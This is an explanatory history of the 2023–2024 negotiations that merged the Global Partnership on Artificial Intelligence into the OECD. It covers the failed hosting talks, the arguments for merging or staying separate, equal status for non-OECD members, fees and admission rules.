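# Negotiating the merger of the Global Partnership on AI into the OECD, 2023–2024

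## GPAI, the OECD and the end of their hosting agreement

The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) is an international initiative in which governments and outside experts work together on the responsible use of AI. Fifteen founding members launched it in June 2020. For its first four years it was formally separate from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based body through which mostly high-income countries coordinate policy, although the OECD housed its secretariat. The agreement behind that arrangement was due to run out in December 2023. GPAI's members tried that year to negotiate a new one and failed. In July 2024 they announced that GPAI would merge with the OECD's own work on AI and keep its name. (General-purpose AI, an unrelated term, shares the abbreviation.)

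### From a study group to a partnership

The idea grew out of the G7. G7 ministers first raised the need for international discussion of AI at a meeting in Takamatsu in 2016, according to *GPAI東京専門家支援センターの活動について* (2024), a set of slides from NICT, Japan's national institute for communications research. On 7 June 2018, while Canada held the G7 presidency, Canada and France issued the *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (Global Affairs Canada, 2018). The two governments called for an "international study group" that would bring together government experts, scientists, industry and civil society, and work independently with the support of "a small permanent structure".

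By the end of that year the group was called the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence. Canada and France announced its mandate at a G7 conference in December 2018 (Government of Canada, *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use*, 2019). The Prime Minister of Canada published an ambitious draft mandate, under which the panel would produce reports and assessments at its members' request and conduct analysis "in order to guide AI policy development".

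In Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI* (2024), Andrew Wyckoff wrote that the plan for GPAI was modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and that every G7 member except the United States supported it. He wrote that the United States joined in 2020, partly to shape the new body and partly to build a coalition that would isolate China. The Trump administration wanted no association with the climate panel, so the name changed from "International Panel" to "Global Partnership". It also favoured the OECD as host. These motives rest on Wyckoff's word, and the article dates the Canadian and French G7 presidencies a year too early, so its finer details need caution. France held the presidency in 2019, and the two countries formally proposed GPAI at the Biarritz summit that August.

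GPAI launched on 15 June 2020. Its *Joint Statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) lists the signatories as Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Mexico, New Zealand, South Korea, Singapore, Slovenia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. That day, the OECD (2020) announced that it would house the secretariat and settle the outstanding hosting arrangements "in the coming days". By June 2024, membership had almost doubled, to 28 countries and the EU.

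### How GPAI worked before the merger

During the negotiation, GPAI operated under its *Terms of Reference* (2022), which created no legally binding obligations. Governments had the final say through a council that met once a year as the Ministerial Council and three times a year, at the level of officials, as the Executive Council. Three members shared the chair in staggered one-year terms, so the previous and next chairs always supported the Lead Chair. Most decisions needed a two-thirds majority, and the council voted only if a member objected.

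The Multistakeholder Experts Group sat below the governments and had between 100 and 150 members, according to GPAI's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2021). Its members served as individuals, not as representatives of a country or an employer. They worked in four groups, on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation, and carried out applied projects that produced reports, datasets and tools. The terms of reference directed GPAI towards putting the OECD's principles into practice and away from writing "high-level AI norms or policy", a much narrower mandate than that of 2018. A Steering Committee of six government representatives and six experts connected the governments with the Experts Group.

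Two sets of staff supported GPAI. The secretariat at the OECD served the councils and the Steering Committee. It coordinated administration and procedure, but under the terms of reference it had no role in the "technical or substantive aspects" of the experts' work. Expert Support Centres, funded by national governments, helped the experts. CEIMIA in Montreal supported the groups on responsible AI and data governance, and Inria, the French computer science institute, supported the other two groups in Paris. GPAI approved a third centre, at NICT in Tokyo, in December 2023, when the hosting agreement was due to end. NICT's *Establishment of the GPAI Tokyo Expert Support Center* (2024) gives the centre's opening date as 1 July 2024, two days before ministers announced the merger.

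The OECD hosted GPAI but did not run it. It was a permanent observer in GPAI's bodies and could contribute to discussions. GPAI's members paid for the secretariat through equal voluntary contributions. Every GPAI publication had to carry a disclaimer that GPAI was "a separate entity from the OECD" and that its opinions were not the OECD's.

### The OECD's parallel work on AI

In May 2019 the OECD adopted its Recommendation on AI, a non-binding standard with five principles for trustworthy AI and five recommendations to governments. GPAI took the Recommendation as its foundation and copied the principles word for word into an annex to its terms of reference, so that countries that had not adhered to the Recommendation could still agree to its principles.

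The OECD created its own expert bodies around the Recommendation and described their history in a guide for its experts (OECD, 2024). Its digital policy committee convened an informal expert group in 2018 to do preparatory work on the principles. In July 2019 the committee agreed to turn the group into a standing network, ONE AI, which first met in early 2020. The network's members were volunteers from government, business, trade unions, universities and civil society. They gave advice but could not make official decisions.

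In early 2022 the committee made one of these informal groups, the one on national AI policies, into an official OECD body called the Working Party on AI Governance, or AIGO. Its members are mainly national officials responsible for AI policy, and it directs the OECD's AI programme, as the OECD's *About AIGO* explains. At a joint session on 16 October 2023, AIGO and its parent committee approved a new definition of an "AI system" for the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*, according to the Recommendation's background section.

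From 2022, two bodies with staff at the OECD each had government delegates at the top and a network of outside experts underneath. Their membership overlapped heavily, and their subjects did to some extent. GPAI had a working group on data governance and ONE AI had one on data and privacy; GPAI worked on responsible AI and ONE AI on risk and accountability. ONE AI also covered matters that GPAI's four groups did not name, such as AI incidents and the climate effects of computing. GPAI's ministers at first declared no conflict between the two bodies. Meeting in Tokyo in November 2022, they noted that AIGO "complements GPAI's project-based approach" (GPAI, 2022). In the same declaration, they appealed to members to help finance the secretariat.

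### The failed talks of 2023

The main record of what followed is the concept note of 26 June 2024 (GPAI, 2024), which sets out the terms of the merger and opens with a page on how members arrived at them. GPAI's secretariat drafted the note at the members' request, so the fullest account of the negotiation comes from an office whose own future was at stake. Members approved the text, but it is a brief official summary with no minutes attached.

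The hosting agreement was a memorandum of understanding between Canada, France and the OECD, set to end in December 2023. The talks on a successor involved "GPAI Members" in general, which is consistent with the 2022 terms of reference, which base hosting on an agreement between the OECD and the members. If that wording is exact, the replacement concerned many more governments than the original.

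The concept note records only that those talks "did not conclude successfully". It does not identify the disputed clauses, the governments that rejected them, or whether the obstacle lay among the members or between them and the OECD. GPAI's *2023 Ministerial Declaration* (2023), which ministers approved in New Delhi on 13 December 2023, does not mention the talks. Wyckoff's article describes GPAI's weaknesses, including unstable funding and members' sense that Canada and France controlled the work, but does not discuss the collapse of the hosting talks. No public account of the reasons has come to light. Disagreements over money or control, which both feature in the later arguments for a merger, may have caused the talks to fail, but no document links either to the failure.

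Members responded by supporting a six-month extension of the hosting arrangement, to 30 June 2024. The stated purpose was to give them time to agree on a "long-term, sustainable governance model". At the December summit the two councils also welcomed the chair's proposal for a small working group on GPAI's future structure. The note identifies the proposer only as "the Chair", which could mean Japan, whose year as chair was ending, or India, which took over for 2024.

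In their public declaration that week, however, ministers committed to strengthening GPAI's "independent and unique identity". They listed the OECD with the G20, the G7 and UNESCO among the other international forums GPAI should engage with. The declaration gave no indication that the secretariat's hosting was secure for only another six months.

### From two options to one text

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
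| December 2023 | The hosting agreement reaches its original end date; an extension runs to 30 June 2024 |
| January–May 2024 | The small working group meets five times |
| 7 March | The Executive Council chooses a merger with the OECD over a secretariat elsewhere |
| 4 June | The Executive Council approves draft GPAI(2024)4/REV1, subject to changes |
| 7 June | A revised draft appears as GPAI(2024)5 |
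| 26 June | The Executive Council approves the final text, GPAI(2024)5/REV2 |
| 28 June | Deadline for comments from the Ministerial Council |
| 30 June | The extended hosting arrangement expires |
| 3 July | The Ministerial Council meets in New Delhi and announces the integrated partnership |
| 26 July | The EU's member states complete their approval |
| 12–14 November | The merged body holds its first Plenary meeting, in Paris |

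Eighteen of GPAI's 29 members joined the small working group at the start. The concept note does not name them. They discussed what GPAI was for, who should take part and how, what it should produce, and how to govern it. On 7 March they put two options to the Executive Council. GPAI could keep its existing governance and move its secretariat out of the OECD, or it could form a new joint body with the OECD under the GPAI name. Neither option included the renewed hosting agreement that members had spent 2023 trying to negotiate, and both would end the arrangement under which the OECD hosted GPAI without running it.

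The Executive Council took the second option the same day. The note gives neither a vote count nor the arguments on each side. Under the terms of reference, two-thirds of the members could have carried the decision over objections, so the choice is not in itself proof that all 29 agreed. The council sent the working group back to fill in the details and set four priorities for it:

- to retain GPAI's identity and brand;
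- to foster inclusive participation and representation of countries;
- to make sure that operations served the members;
- to ease engagement with the experts, including the support centres, and allow for varied kinds of output.

The working group discussed the text again on 13 May, and it then went through several versions. The Executive Council approved a draft on 4 June on condition that it clarify the role of the Expert Support Centres. After the revised version came out, a member whom the note does not identify asked for further clarification on equal status between OECD and non-OECD countries and on oversight of the budget. The council settled the last clarifications at its meeting on 26 June and sent the text to ministers.

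The Ministerial Council was to approve the note by written procedure. Ministers had two days to comment, and if none did by 28 June, the text would count as approved. GPAI's rules normally allowed two weeks for objections, but the Lead Chair (India) could shorten the period after consulting the two supporting chairs (Japan and Serbia). The deadline was probably short because 28 June was a Friday and the hosting arrangement expired that Sunday. It is not public whether any government sent comments, but the version that ministers later annexed to their declaration was still REV2, so any comments did not lead to a new text.

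The Ministerial Council met in New Delhi on 3 July. India's government reported that members reached consensus "after extensive discussions and deliberations" (Press Information Bureau, *6th meeting of the GPAI Ministerial Council held on 3rd July 2024*, 2024). If the written procedure had run as planned, the terms of the merger were already fixed by then, and those discussions would have been about the declaration or taken place in the preceding months. In the declaration, the ministers of GPAI (2024) recalled their commitment of the previous December to an independent identity and announced "an integrated partnership with the OECD". The OECD (2024) put the initial membership at 44 countries, while NICT gave 45, presumably because it included the EU.

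One member, the EU, completed its formalities only after the announcement. Three weeks later, on 24 July, the Council of the European Union's *Written procedure to approve the Global India AI Summit Ministerial Declaration* (2024) asked the EU's member states to approve the declaration and the concept note as non-binding instruments. All of them had voted in favour by the afternoon of 26 July, as the Council's *End of written procedure* (2024) confirms. The merged body began work under its new structure that autumn, when government delegates and experts met at the OECD's conference centre in Paris, as described in NICT's *Report on Participation in the GPAI Plenary Meeting* (2024).

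## The case for a merger and the case for a separate secretariat

In March 2024 the Executive Council had to choose between moving GPAI's secretariat out of the OECD, while keeping GPAI's governance unchanged, and forming a joint body under the OECD's rules of procedure. GPAI's concept note gives arguments for the merger but none for separation, and it does not mention a possible new host for the secretariat. The case for separation has to be inferred from what ministers and officials said before March 2024 and from the rules that a separate GPAI would have kept.

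Andrew Wyckoff made the fullest case for the merger in a Brookings article published in September 2024, after the decision. His Brookings biography says he spent more than a decade as the OECD's director for science, technology and innovation, where he oversaw the development of its working party on AI and hosted GPAI. According to his OECD profile, he retired in July 2023, before the hosting agreement's original end date and before members chose between the two options. He writes with inside knowledge of GPAI's early years, but he had also run the department whose AI work overlapped with GPAI's.

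### Arguments for merging

The secretariat argued in the concept note that a merger would avoid "two separate but overlapping Secretariats" and reduce costs. Three of the five countries that the note lists on GPAI's Steering Committee in June 2024 (Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) also sat on the bureau that led AIGO, the OECD's working party on AI. PwC's *イノベーションの促進に資するAIガバナンスに関する国際的な動向の調査* (2024), a survey of AI governance written for Japan's economy ministry, lists 28 GPAI countries, of which 22 belonged to the OECD. Those 22 already paid for the OECD's AI programme through its core budget, so a GPAI secretariat elsewhere would have left them funding two offices. The other six, Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore, did not contribute to that budget. The secretariat expected them to save as well, because the annual fee it proposed for them was lower than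 what members already paid towards GPAI's secretariat.

Wyckoff traced GPAI's financial problems to its founding. To attract members, the founders let them expect that contributions would be small, voluntary or in kind, and the need for regular funding became clear only slowly. The uncertainty led to frequent staff turnover and slowed the work. The support centres in Montreal and Paris also made it harder to raise money, because governments find it nearly impossible to give money to another government's centre but can fund an international organisation fairly easily.

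GPAI was trying to broaden its project funding before the merger. In October 2023 the head of its secretariat, Alan Paic, told the Internet Governance Forum, a UN meeting on internet policy, that France and Canada had historically provided the basic budget for projects. He said GPAI was about to add a seed fund to which all members could contribute, and that members could also support projects in kind. This account relies on raw captions (IGF, 2023) that contain many transcription errors, but the main points are clear.

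A merger offered steadier funding, since the OECD combines members' dues with voluntary contributions for particular projects. It also removed a legal obstacle. The secretariat wrote that members would not need a memorandum of understanding "solely for funding purposes", because the joint body would follow the OECD's financial rules. That was probably attractive after the failed talks of 2023.

Wyckoff's estimate for a new international body suggests how much a separate secretariat might have cost. He wrote that the founders of such a body should plan on at least 5 to 7 million US dollars a year, guaranteed for five years, but he did not break the figure down or apply it to a separate GPAI. In the concept note, the secretariat put the existing contribution at €54,000, apparently per member per year, which would come to about €1.6 million a year if all 29 members paid. The two sums are not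 directly comparable, because national governments paid for the support centres separately and GPAI already had experts and projects. Even so, an independent secretariat would have had to replace whatever the OECD provided as host, and GPAI's ministers had been appealing for contributions since 2022.

Wyckoff thought that disagreement about GPAI's purpose was a deeper problem than money. Experts joined expecting to recommend policy. The United States and some large European countries insisted that policy and norms were the job of officials with formal mandates, meeting at places such as the OECD and the European Commission. They wanted GPAI to supply technical tools for carrying out those policies. According to Wyckoff, the mismatch frustrated the experts and left GPAI with few useful outputs.

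One project shows how hard it was to keep the two roles apart. GPAI's experts on social media studied how to recognise text and images produced by foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots. According to PwC's summary, they concluded that the law should require developers to demonstrate a reliable detection tool before releasing such a model to the public. Inma Martinez, who chaired the Experts Group, told the forum that the project was a technological answer to a technological problem, not a policy. Paic told the same audience that some countries had already included the idea in their legislation. Inside the OECD, GPAI could put such a proposal directly to the government delegates who prepare the OECD's recommendations. Wyckoff expected such a channel, and the OECD (2024) described the merger as linking policy development and research.

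Wyckoff also argued that most members felt little ownership of GPAI. The two centres organised the working groups, so Canada and France in effect ran all the substantive work, and other countries had no clear way to contribute. Members had started to loosen this arrangement without a merger. India had convened members and experts on the subjects of three of the four working groups, Japan had proposed a third centre, and GPAI planned to involve national AI institutes. But moving the secretariat would not have increased members' sense of ownership any further, because GPAI's governance would have stayed the same.

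Meanwhile, the OECD was producing the kind of practical work that governments had wanted from GPAI. Wyckoff's examples were a definition of AI, a classification scheme that supported risk management, a project to define and track AI incidents, and a collection of tools for addressing problems such as bias in training data. The OECD's expert network, ONE AI, contributed to this work. Wyckoff wrote that these results attracted experts who wanted their work to have an effect.

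Wyckoff concluded from this that governments should adapt a body with a proven record before they build a new one. He based this on the idea of a "regime complex", a network of partly overlapping institutions with no hierarchy among them. The idea supports the merger less than he suggests, because he also credits such networks with being more agile and harder for any one party to capture. On that view, the overlap between two AI bodies is not a fault. His evidence that GPAI was short of money and unsure of its mission is a stronger reason for change than the overlap.

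### Arguments for staying separate

In GPAI's declaration of December 2023, ministers promised it an independent identity, which is the best evidence that members valued separation. They tied that identity to the goal of "practical approaches" to trustworthy AI and called GPAI a "nodal initiative", meaning a hub for international cooperation. They knew about the risk of duplication, but their remedy was closer engagement with the OECD and other bodies.

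The commitment to independence weakened within months. When the Executive Council chose the merger in March, it asked the working group to retain GPAI's "identity and brand" but did not use the word "independent". In GPAI's declaration of July 2024, ministers reaffirmed their commitment to a diverse membership but only recalled their commitment to independence.

A separate GPAI would also have been free to put applied projects ahead of policy papers. The ministers of 2023 had stressed such projects and added sustainable agriculture as a new theme. PwC counted 19 projects that year across the four working groups, and several went well beyond writing reports:

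- In the pandemic project, researchers combined several models of how an infection spreads. The combined model's average prediction error was at least 50 per cent lower than that of its components.
- In India, ten people labelled 1,000 political tweets from two elections, in a pilot of a more open way to train the software that filters harmful content.
- A project on responsible AI drew applications from 23 teams in 14 countries. GPAI's experts mentored five of them, including an Indian team working on home healthcare and a Mexican one mapping forests.

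PwC considered GPAI's published work substantial in quality and quantity, which seems to conflict with Wyckoff's "dearth of useful outputs". PwC was not neutral, since its contract included publicising GPAI's activities in Japan. The two may also have judged usefulness differently. A government looking for a definition to put into law would have found more at the OECD, while a hospital or a small company might have preferred a tested tool.

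The experts' independence from the secretariat was a further reason to keep the existing rules. At the forum, Yoichi Iida of Japan's communications ministry said that GPAI's strength lay in its expert-led structure and that governments should support the experts' projects. In the merged body, government delegates would have to approve official publications before they came out. Wyckoff saw the trade-off differently, because the OECD had given outside groups a formal role since 2008, with seats at meetings, access to most documents and the chance to speak directly with governments. Experts who cared more about influencing officials than about being independent of them therefore had reason to prefer the OECD to the old GPAI.

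A separate secretariat may also have looked better for recruiting developing countries. GPAI reserved a Steering Committee seat for an emerging or developing country, and in 2023 its ministers promised a particular focus on low- and middle-income countries. The OECD consists mostly of rich countries, and a government without a vote there might have hesitated to join a body under OECD rules. This concern is an inference from the two memberships. The concept note and the two declarations do not mention it, but the merger terms repeatedly promise equal treatment, which suggests that members expected the question to come up.

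GPAI's record offers some support for the concern that a merger would hurt recruitment. GPAI nearly doubled its membership as a formally separate body, adding countries such as Argentina, Brazil and Senegal, and Wyckoff called this growth its most demonstrable success. But all those countries joined while the OECD housed the secretariat and the OECD's principles served as GPAI's foundation, so the association had not kept them away. Members had no experience from which to judge how a full merger would affect recruitment.

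### The effect of the June deadline

When the Executive Council made its choice on 7 March, the hosting arrangement had 115 days left to run. A secretariat outside the OECD would have needed a new host, a legal basis for employing staff and a budget, and members had failed in 2023 to agree terms even with a host they already knew. The joint body could draw on existing staff, procedures and a core budget. For the merger, members only needed to approve a concept note by the end of June, and the first Plenary could wait until the autumn. The timetable therefore favoured the merger even for a government that saw equal merit in both options.

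Separation was still possible despite the deadline. The hosting arrangement had already received one six-month extension, and members could have asked for another to cover a move. The concept note does not record whether anyone did, or whether the OECD would have agreed. The OECD would have had to consent, and it had a strong bargaining position as both the existing host and the prospective partner.

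Members also chose almost four months before the deadline. If they had widely supported a separate secretariat, the obvious step in March would have been to seek more time and look for a host. Instead, the council asked the working group to develop only the merger option. This suggests that cost and doubts about GPAI's performance influenced the decision, along with the deadline. But the decision would also be consistent with the OECD having privately refused another extension.

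### Where individual members stood

The national statements that name a position on the merger date from July 2024 or later, when governments had a joint result to present. They are good evidence that a government accepted the merger, but not of what it had wanted in March. In the clearest of them, Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources reported that Australia "supported the creation of an integrated partnership" at the New Delhi meeting and hoped to draw on both bodies' experts for its own AI policy.

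A contested decision needed a two-thirds majority, or 20 of the 29 members. The 22 members that were also OECD countries could therefore have chosen the merger without any other votes if they were united, but it is not public whether they were.

India's aims for GPAI were the most ambitious on record. At the forum in October 2023, an Indian official, Kavita Bhatia, said India wanted GPAI to become the point of contact for information, standards and frameworks on AI, as the World Health Organization is for health. That was a much larger role than GPAI's terms of reference allowed. A merger would bring GPAI closer to an established standard-setter but place it inside an organisation to which India did not belong. India and the other members outside the OECD therefore had a clear interest in the clarifications on equal status and budget oversight that "a member" requested in June. The concept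 note does not indicate which member this was.

India's government presented the outcome as a national success. Its IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote in the summit report (GPAI, 2024) that the consensus "underscores India's leadership in the global AI discourse". India later hosted the merged body's ministerial Council in New Delhi in February 2026, according to the co-chairs' summary (GPAI, 2026).

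Canada and France had reasons both to support a merger and to oppose it. Wyckoff wrote that they had wanted an independent institution under their own leadership and valued the OECD mainly for its legal and administrative convenience. A merger threatened their influence, but it could also relieve them of some of the cost of GPAI, which they had largely borne. Canada, at least, worked with the new arrangement once it was in place. In October 2024, while chairing the OECD's Global Strategy Group, Canada invited the three support centres to share a booth at a side event in Paris, according to NICT's *Participation in the OECD Global Strategic Group* (2024).

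Japan's main concern seems to have been its planned support centre. PwC's report lists the government's aims for it, including a continuing part in international rule-making on generative AI and benefits for Japanese industry. Either a merger or a separate secretariat could have served those aims. In May 2024, two months after the Executive Council's choice, Prime Minister Fumio Kishida told an OECD ministerial meeting that Japan would establish the centre, according to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of the Meeting of the OECD Council at Ministerial Level* (2024). The government evidently saw no conflict between the centre and the merger.

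According to Wyckoff, the United States had favoured the OECD as GPAI's host since GPAI was founded because it wanted the two bodies to coordinate their work. Serbia had a more immediate interest because it was next in line to lead GPAI, and the concept note protected its turn by making it co-chair of the new Plenary for 2025.

| Member | Recorded statements and acts | What they suggest |
|---|---|---|
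| India | Its officials told the IGF that GPAI should do for AI what the WHO does for health. Its IT minister welcomed the merger in the summit report from GPAI. | India wanted a prominent GPAI and, as a non-member of the OECD, had reason to insist on equal status. |
| Canada | It helped fund GPAI's projects, as the secretariat's head told the IGF. It invited the centres to an OECD event after the merger, according to NICT. | Canada stood to lose influence and save money. It accepted the result, but its first preference is unclear. |
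| France | It helped fund GPAI's projects, as the secretariat's head told the IGF. Wyckoff's article for Brookings describes its early hopes for an independent body. | France had much the same mixed interests as Canada, including a national centre to protect. |
| United States | It supported hosting by the OECD at the founding, according to Wyckoff's article for Brookings. | The merger fits that preference, but a different administration was in office by 2024. |
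| Japan | An official praised GPAI's expert-led structure at the IGF. The prime minister confirmed plans for the Tokyo centre in May 2024, according to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. | Japan probably cared more about the experts and its centre than about where the secretariat sat. |
| Serbia | Its minister addressed the July 2024 meeting, according to the Press Information Bureau. Members elected it as the next lead chair. | Serbia had reason to protect its chairmanship and, as a non-member of the OECD, its equal status. |
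| Australia | It supported the merger at the July 2024 meeting, according to its Department of Industry, Science and Resources. | Australia backed the final terms. Its view of the two options in March is unclear. |

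## Equal status, money and the admission of new countries

The merger brought in the 16 OECD countries that had stayed out of GPAI, so the six GPAI members from outside the OECD (Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore) went from just over a fifth of the membership to about a seventh. They were also joining a body inside an organisation where they had no vote, so the terms on decisions, fees and admission mattered more to them than to the other members.

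### Equal footing and consensus

GPAI's concept note defines equal footing as "no distinctions or disparities between members in any aspect of the operation" of the partnership. The definition covers discussions and decisions, the programme of work, and who may join or observe. It also extends to jobs supporting the partnership. The secretariat wrote that arrangements were under way to let nationals of every member compete for these posts, with selection on merit, but it gave no date.

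The promise of equal status has force because the merged partnership decides by consensus. In the old GPAI, a two-thirds majority could settle most disputes. If members had kept that rule for 44 countries and the EU, 30 votes would have been enough, and the 38 OECD countries could have carried any decision without the other six. Under consensus, any member, whether Senegal or the United States, can block a decision.

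This is more than the OECD gives some non-members in its ordinary committees. The OECD's *Participation Plan* for its digital policy committee and AIGO allows candidates for OECD membership to take part in all discussions except confidential sessions, but not in decisions.

The new partnership has three governing bodies:

| Body | Who takes part | What it does | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plenary | All members, with outside groups as observers | Decides on the work programme, budget, publications and new members | At least twice a year |
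| Steering Group | Interested members, outside groups and the co-chairs of expert groups | Prepares proposals for the Plenary but decides nothing | Frequent, for example monthly |
| Council | Ministers of all members, with senior representatives of outside groups | Gives general direction and endorses the Plenary's decisions | Normally once a year |

Most of the power lies with the Plenary. The Steering Group has some influence because it prepares the agenda, and only some members sit on it. Under the concept note, the Steering Group for the rest of 2024 consisted of the countries on GPAI's old Steering Committee and those on AIGO's bureau, 15 countries and the EU in total. Only India and Serbia were from outside the OECD, which was close to the non-OECD countries' share of the whole membership, where they numbered six.

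Countries outside the OECD have fared better in the selection of chairs. India, as GPAI's Lead Chair, and the Slovak Republic, as chair of AIGO, led the Plenary together in 2024. Serbia and the Slovak Republic followed in 2025, and Digital Today, a Korean news outlet, reported that South Korea and Singapore would serve in 2026. Each pair has included one OECD member and one non-member. The concept note guaranteed India's and Serbia's turns, but it left later choices to the Plenary and did not require such a pairing. Singapore's selection is therefore better evidence of equal treatment than India's or Serbia's.

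Consensus also has drawbacks, which became clear at the first Council meeting after the merger, in Belgrade on 4 December 2024. In GPAI's New Delhi declaration in July, ministers had reaffirmed their commitment to both the OECD Recommendation and UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI. When someone in Belgrade suggested citing the UNESCO text again, the chair kept to the negotiated draft because members did not all agree on the reference. The summary record by GPAI (2024) does not identify who wanted it or who objected. Everyone supported the final text, but the declaration could not take effect until every delegation had completed its internal approvals, and one needed more time.

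That meeting's list of confirmed heads of delegation covers all six non-OECD countries, with Senegal and Singapore joining by video, but only 30 of the 38 OECD countries. The six evidently thought the new Council worth their time, though attendance is weak evidence of influence.

### What the June clarifications added

A request for clarification from "a member" in June 2024 led to changes in three passages of the concept note, all of which concern the position of countries outside the OECD. The secretariat listed the passages but did not mark the new wording, so it is unclear which sentences were added or changed in response.

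Paragraph 8 places the partnership under the OECD's rules of procedure. Paragraph 9 gives members some room to adapt those procedures by letting the partnership decide its working methods by consensus, with members on an equal footing "irrespective of their OECD membership status".

The second set of changes is in the sections on the Council and membership. The membership section defines equal footing and contains the commitment on secretariat posts. Either may have appeared in a shorter form in the earlier draft.

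Paragraph 16 gives the partnership the right to approve its own budget and financing, including the contributions of members outside the OECD's core budget. Since the Plenary works by consensus, any of those members can refuse an increase in its own fee. This was probably the most useful of the changes for a government worried about paying for a body that others control.

Ministers repeated most of these points in the New Delhi declaration. They promised that all members would take part equally in activities and decisions, and would agree by consensus on new members, observers and work priorities. They repeated the wording on working methods almost exactly. The budget appears only in the annexed concept note. Neither text is legally binding, so a member that felt slighted would have no formal remedy except to withhold its consent.

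### The limits set by OECD rules and the OECD budget

Members are on an equal footing within the partnership, but the partnership operates inside the OECD, whose 38 member countries set the rules on procedure, finance and data protection that it has to follow. A non-OECD country like India can propose a different working method under paragraph 9, but it has no vote if the change would require the OECD to amend its own rules. The note does not explain how members should resolve a conflict between a method they have agreed on and an OECD rule.

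The same imbalance affects the OECD Recommendation on AI, which is now the basis of the partnership. The OECD's governing Council revised the Recommendation on 3 May 2024, while GPAI's working group was still discussing the merger. The revision added material on disinformation and environmental sustainability, and on ways to override, repair or shut down AI systems that risk causing undue harm. The six had no vote in that Council, and any future revision would go through the same body, even though they are supposed to have equal rights in the partnership.

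The partnership first approves its budget by consensus, and the OECD then adopts it as part of the overall OECD budget. Countries outside the OECD can veto the budget at the first stage but have no vote at the second, while OECD countries take part in both. The concept note has no procedure for cases where the OECD later cuts an amount that the partnership had approved.

These limits affect staffing and resources more than the content of the work. Members choose the chairs, approve reports and set priorities in the Plenary, where the six can block a decision. But the work needs staff, and most of the secretariat's money comes through a process that the six do not control.

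### Who pays

The secretariat's main source of funds is the core budget of the OECD's AI programme, to which all OECD countries contribute. Members that do not pay into the core budget owe a flat annual fee. The concept note proposed to set it "initially" at €20,000, and the OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* gives the same figure for new members in 2026. According to a footnote in the concept note, countries that also take part in the OECD's digital policy committee or AIGO owe only the GPAI fee.

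The secretariat compared the €20,000 fee with "current contributions" of €54,000. It did not specify whether each member paid €54,000, but the figure makes sense only if they did. The secretariat presented the new terms as a saving, but if €54,000 had been the total for all 29 members, it would have come to less than €1,900 each, and the new fee would have been a steep increase. GPAI's rules also called for equal contributions, which fits a standard amount per member.

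On that reading, the fee for each of the six fell by €34,000, or 63 per cent. Together they would pay €120,000 a year, compared with €324,000 if all had paid the old fee in full. These sums leave out the EU, which takes part in the OECD's work but is not one of its 38 members. The concept note does not state whether the EU owes the fee.

The new fees replace only a small part of the old income, since €120,000 is less than 8 per cent of what 29 full contributions would have brought in. The merged secretariat may need less money, but it still depends on OECD countries continuing to fund AI work from the core budget. The low fee makes membership affordable for the six, but it also means they pay for very little of the secretariat they are supposed to direct as equals.

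Members can also make voluntary contributions, for instance to a particular project. This lets richer governments get more of the work they want, although the Plenary still has to approve the programme.

The regular budget does not cover Council meetings. Under the concept note, the country chairing the partnership is expected to pay for them, whether it holds them at home or at the OECD in Paris. For a small or poor country, a ministerial meeting could easily cost more than its annual fee. Members allowed for other arrangements and have already used one. When Singapore and South Korea co-chaired the Council in New Delhi in February 2026, India's IT ministry hosted the meeting alongside India's AI Impact Summit, according to GPAI's meeting summary (2026).

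### Stricter conditions for newcomers

None of the partnership's 44 original countries had to apply. The concept note accepted that each had either adhered to the OECD Recommendation or agreed to the principles copied into GPAI's terms of reference.

Only three of the six had adhered to the Recommendation itself by the end of 2023. The OECD's (2024) report to its ministers on how governments were carrying out the Recommendation listed eight non-member adherents: Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Malta, Peru, Romania, Singapore and Ukraine. India, Senegal and Serbia were not among them, so they entered the partnership through the copied principles.

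At least two of those three had probably not adhered a year after the merger. When Saudi Arabia adhered in June 2025, Saudi Gazette's *In a boost with global standard, Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation* (2025) put the number of adherents outside the OECD at ten. If that count is correct and no country had withdrawn, only one other country had adhered since December 2023.

The gap is mostly a matter of form. The Recommendation is not legally binding on anyone, and in July 2024 the ministers of GPAI's members, including these three, reaffirmed their "collective commitment" to it. But newcomers do not get the same choice. The concept note gave adherence as an example of a condition that members might agree on. The OECD's membership page now makes it compulsory, along with two other conditions:

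- The country must show that it plays an active part in advancing responsible AI, grounded in human rights, both at home and internationally.
- It must be able to nominate experts who know enough about AI to contribute to the partnership's work.

An interested government first writes to the secretariat. After a preliminary examination, the secretariat may invite it to fill in an application form, which goes unaltered to all existing members. The applicant may attend meetings while members consider its case. Members decide by consensus, so any one of them can keep an applicant out, including a member that has never adhered to the Recommendation. If they agree, the country completes its entry through an exchange of letters with the OECD.

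### Two new members by 2026

In the New Delhi declaration, ministers called on other countries to join whether or not they belonged to the OECD, and repeated the previous year's promise to focus on low- and middle-income countries. Several delegations in Belgrade again stressed that membership should be inclusive, but no country joined for about 19 months after the merger.

Malta was the first new country to join. Its government announced on 13 February 2026 that members had accepted its application (Malta's Ministry for the Economy, *Malta joins the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)*, 2026). Saudi Arabia's entry became public on 21 February (Arab News, *Saudi Arabia joins global AI alliance*, 2026), eight months after the kingdom adhered to the Recommendation. The OECD's history of the partnership lists no later entrant, and its 2026 membership list has 46 countries and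 the EU.

| Date | Member countries (without the EU) | Outside the OECD | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | 14 | 2 | 14% |
| June 2024, before the merger | 28 | 6 | 21% |
| July 2024, after the merger | 44 | 6 | 14% |
| February 2026 | 46 | 8 | 17% |

Most of the growth in membership since June 2024 came from the merger, and only Malta and Saudi Arabia have joined through recruitment. Both are high-income countries, so their admission doesn't advance the stated focus on poorer ones. Senegal is still the only African member.

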